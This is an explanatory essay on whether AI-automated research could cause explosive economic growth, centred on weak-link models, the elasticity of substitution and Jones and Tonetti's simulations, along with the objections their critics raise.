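Adding more researchers also can't always make up for a lack of skill. Jones's equation treats all research effort as the same kind, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, if an AI model can't choose promising experiments, running a million copies of it may not solve the problem.

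On the other hand, the skill of AI researchers can grow in a way that human skill can't. Every new person starts learning from nothing, so schooling has only a level effect. A trained AI model is more like the design of Romer's disk drive, because developers pay for the training once and every chip that can run the model then provides a researcher with the same skill. Ord's equation counts only gains in efficiency, which is why he calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

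## What could still hold growth back?

Jones objects to the explosive results he helped derive, because machines have been taking over research tasks for a century and growth has not sped up. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, extends the objection to technology in general. US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year through the 150 years that brought electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, he notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

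Jones thinks it is possible, though pessimistic, that AI will just be the next invention needed to keep growth at 2%. His main explanation for why growth might not speed up is that production requires many different tasks, and the ones that improve slowly hold back total output.

### Weak links

Economists call such tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

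The strength of weak links depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If Yᵢ is the output of task i, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum. The other terms remain, and they keep total output finite. In a competitive economy, each task's part of the sum equals its share of total spending. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, 1 − s of the sum is left, and output rises by a factor of

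(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the economy resembles a worker who does the steps of a job one after another. If a machine instantly does a step that used to take 2% of the worker's time, the worker finishes about 2% more jobs. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would make the US only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also considered the automation of all work that people can do remotely at a computer. They assumed that this work accounts for a third of output. With σ = 0.3, making it infinitely productive raises output by 19%. The formula gives very different gains for other values of σ:

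| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (computer-based work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

These gains assume that the output of all other tasks stays the same, but displaced office workers could take up other work. If they doubled the output of the remaining human tasks, which account for another third of the economy, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

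Jones and Tonetti based their choice of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labour. Most of the estimates they cite lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These figures set an upper limit on σ, because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from workers to machines. They also point to the share of US business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.6, and at 0.6 the gain from automating computer-based work would be 84%.

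Weak links delay AI's benefits, but Jones warns that they may bring harm sooner. AI has to improve nearly every link to make an economy much richer, while an attacker using it to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

### How much past growth came from automation?

To see how weak links had affected growth so far, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. Official statistics don't cover this, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one in each decade.

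By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti assumed that the tasks machines took over used a lot of labour on average, and calculated that machines' productivity at their own tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

Jones and Tonetti find that at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved at that pace but had never taken on a task that people were still doing in 1950. Machines would have become so good at a third of the tasks that further improvements hardly mattered, while people did the rest about as well as before. On this account, automation has not raised growth above 2% because it was already producing most of that growth.

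The 87% figure is sensitive to its inputs, however. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen without further automation. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, their calculated lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. Repeating it would reveal random errors in the dates, but not a bias common to every run.

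### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then combined this account of automation with Jones's idea production function, setting λ to 1 and β to 3. Research in their model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so both are automated at the same pace. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks that lead to more new ideas. Weak links slow this feedback in the model.

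They ran the model with two settings. In the first, machines improve as they have in US private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines' lead over people has grown by 9.5 points a year.

In the March 2026 draft, if historical patterns continue, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Under historical patterns, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually take over every task.

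Jones presented newer results in May 2026, in a talk with the same title as the essay. The three growth rates marked on the chart for the historical scenario rose slightly, from 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% in March to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%. The marked rates for the faster scenario, now named "Moore's Law Everywhere", rose more, from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%. A critical blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives 2040 as the date for the 13% rate.

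The newer work also seems to use a lower σ. Bayesian Investor puts it at 0.2. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's essay in which automating half of all inputs raises output by 19%, which fits the formula only if σ is 0.2. A lower σ makes weak links limit growth more, so something else in the model must have changed to make the faster scenario even faster than before.

The slow scenario is closer to an explosion than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, for the total strength of the feedback. Growth is explosive if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

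Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With the historical settings, Φ is 0.95. If n is 1%, growth therefore heads for 19% a year, although it takes a very long time to get there. With the computer industry's settings, Φ is about 2.

Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula that connects Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

Here h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), and g is the growth of total output (3%). With these numbers, Φ passes 1 when σ is about 0.32, barely above the 0.3 in the March draft. If σ is 0.2, Φ is about 0.88 and long-run growth is 7%. If σ stays at 0.3 but x is half as large, long-run growth is only 1.3%, lower than today. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether past patterns of automation would eventually lead to an explosion, fast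 but steady growth, or a slowdown. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to these values, because growth starts at 2% and changes slowly in all these cases.

### Could automation outrun the weak links?

Critics of the slow forecast mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that machines will take over the remaining human tasks as slowly as in the past. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. In this view, σ stops mattering for human work once machines can do all the tasks that growth requires. Bayesian Investor also argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when learning began to carry over from one task to another, and that this was too recent to have much effect on Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

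Some evidence supports the claim that AI progress is now broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. Across more than 60,000 evaluations, AI improved gradually on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If progress is this broad, AI is less likely to remain much worse at a few kinds of office work than at the rest.

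Text-based tasks, however, reveal little about physical work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for decades for tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's prediction for robots extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks. Jones cites driverless cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job.

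*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would direct research at the tasks that hold everything else back, because those are the most profitable to improve. The model also can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish AI ideas from any others. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment and who could take over tasks that now depend on people, who improve slowly.

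These objections are reasonable, but the size of their effect is unknown. Companies already had a strong incentive to automate their most expensive bottlenecks during the decades that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate already includes some research directed at bottlenecks. The objections are stronger if AI greatly lowers the cost of automating a new task, as it may for office work.

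Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that their low thresholds for explosive growth assume σ is 1, which rules out weak links. With σ below 1, a large supply of AI workers drives down the price of the tasks they do, so each additional AI worker adds less and less to output and the feedback weakens over time. But Davidson and colleagues found that explosive growth is still possible if machines take on new human tasks fast enough.

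In a simple version of the task model, suppose machines do 81% of tasks and σ is 0.3. If the supply of machine work grows 10% a year faster than the supply of human work, machines must take over between 5% and 6% of the remaining human tasks each year to keep their share of income from falling. That is more than three times the historical rate for private business, and above the rate of just over 4% that Jones and Tonetti found for computers. If the supply of machine work doubled every year, machines would need to take over about a third of those tasks each year. So running more copies of an AI system does not help much unless AI also learns to do more kinds of work.

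### Limits that do not depend on human work

Even without human bottlenecks, research may not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work with a constant λ, so each doubling of the workforce multiplies the flow of ideas by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges this assumption. Researchers can work in parallel only if someone can divide a problem into useful parts and combine the results. If the gain from each doubling shrinks as the workforce grows, a value of λ estimated from millions of human researchers will be too high for billions of AI ones. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though perhaps later.

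Useful ideas may also be finite. In Jones's equation, each improvement is harder to find than the last, but there is always another one. Some technologies have a ceiling. A solar panel that turns over 20% of sunlight into electricity can't become five times as efficient, though it can still get cheaper. If the best possible technology were eight times as productive as today's, growth of 2% a year would reach it in about 105 years, and growth of 30% a year would reach it in about eight. Productivity growth could therefore end soon even if research were fully automated. We can't tell how close the ceiling is from a constant β fitted to past data, because progress can look steady until shortly before it stops.

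An economy that uses the best technology and has machines do all the work could still grow by building more machines, but only while it had the materials, land and energy for them. These inputs become the weak links once human work no longer limits growth. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

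### Research judgement and productivity in 2026

Choosing which problems to work on could be a weak link in research itself. Jones writes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but that people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Poor judgement would slow automated research more in some fields than in others. Where a computer can easily check results, AI can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Poor judgement matters more where an experiment takes months or uses scarce equipment.

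National productivity data offer a more direct check on the forecasts. Imas had previously found no sign of gains from AI in these data, but concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that they had started to appear after a large upward revision. The revision shows that first estimates can change substantially.

Such data can test Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario sooner than their slower one. In the faster scenario, growth is above 4% from the start, so several years of growth near 2% would show that the whole economy was not yet behaving like the computer industry. The slower scenario is much harder to check because annual growth varies too much for one year's data to distinguish 2% from 2.3%, and because nobody knows what productivity growth would have been without AI.
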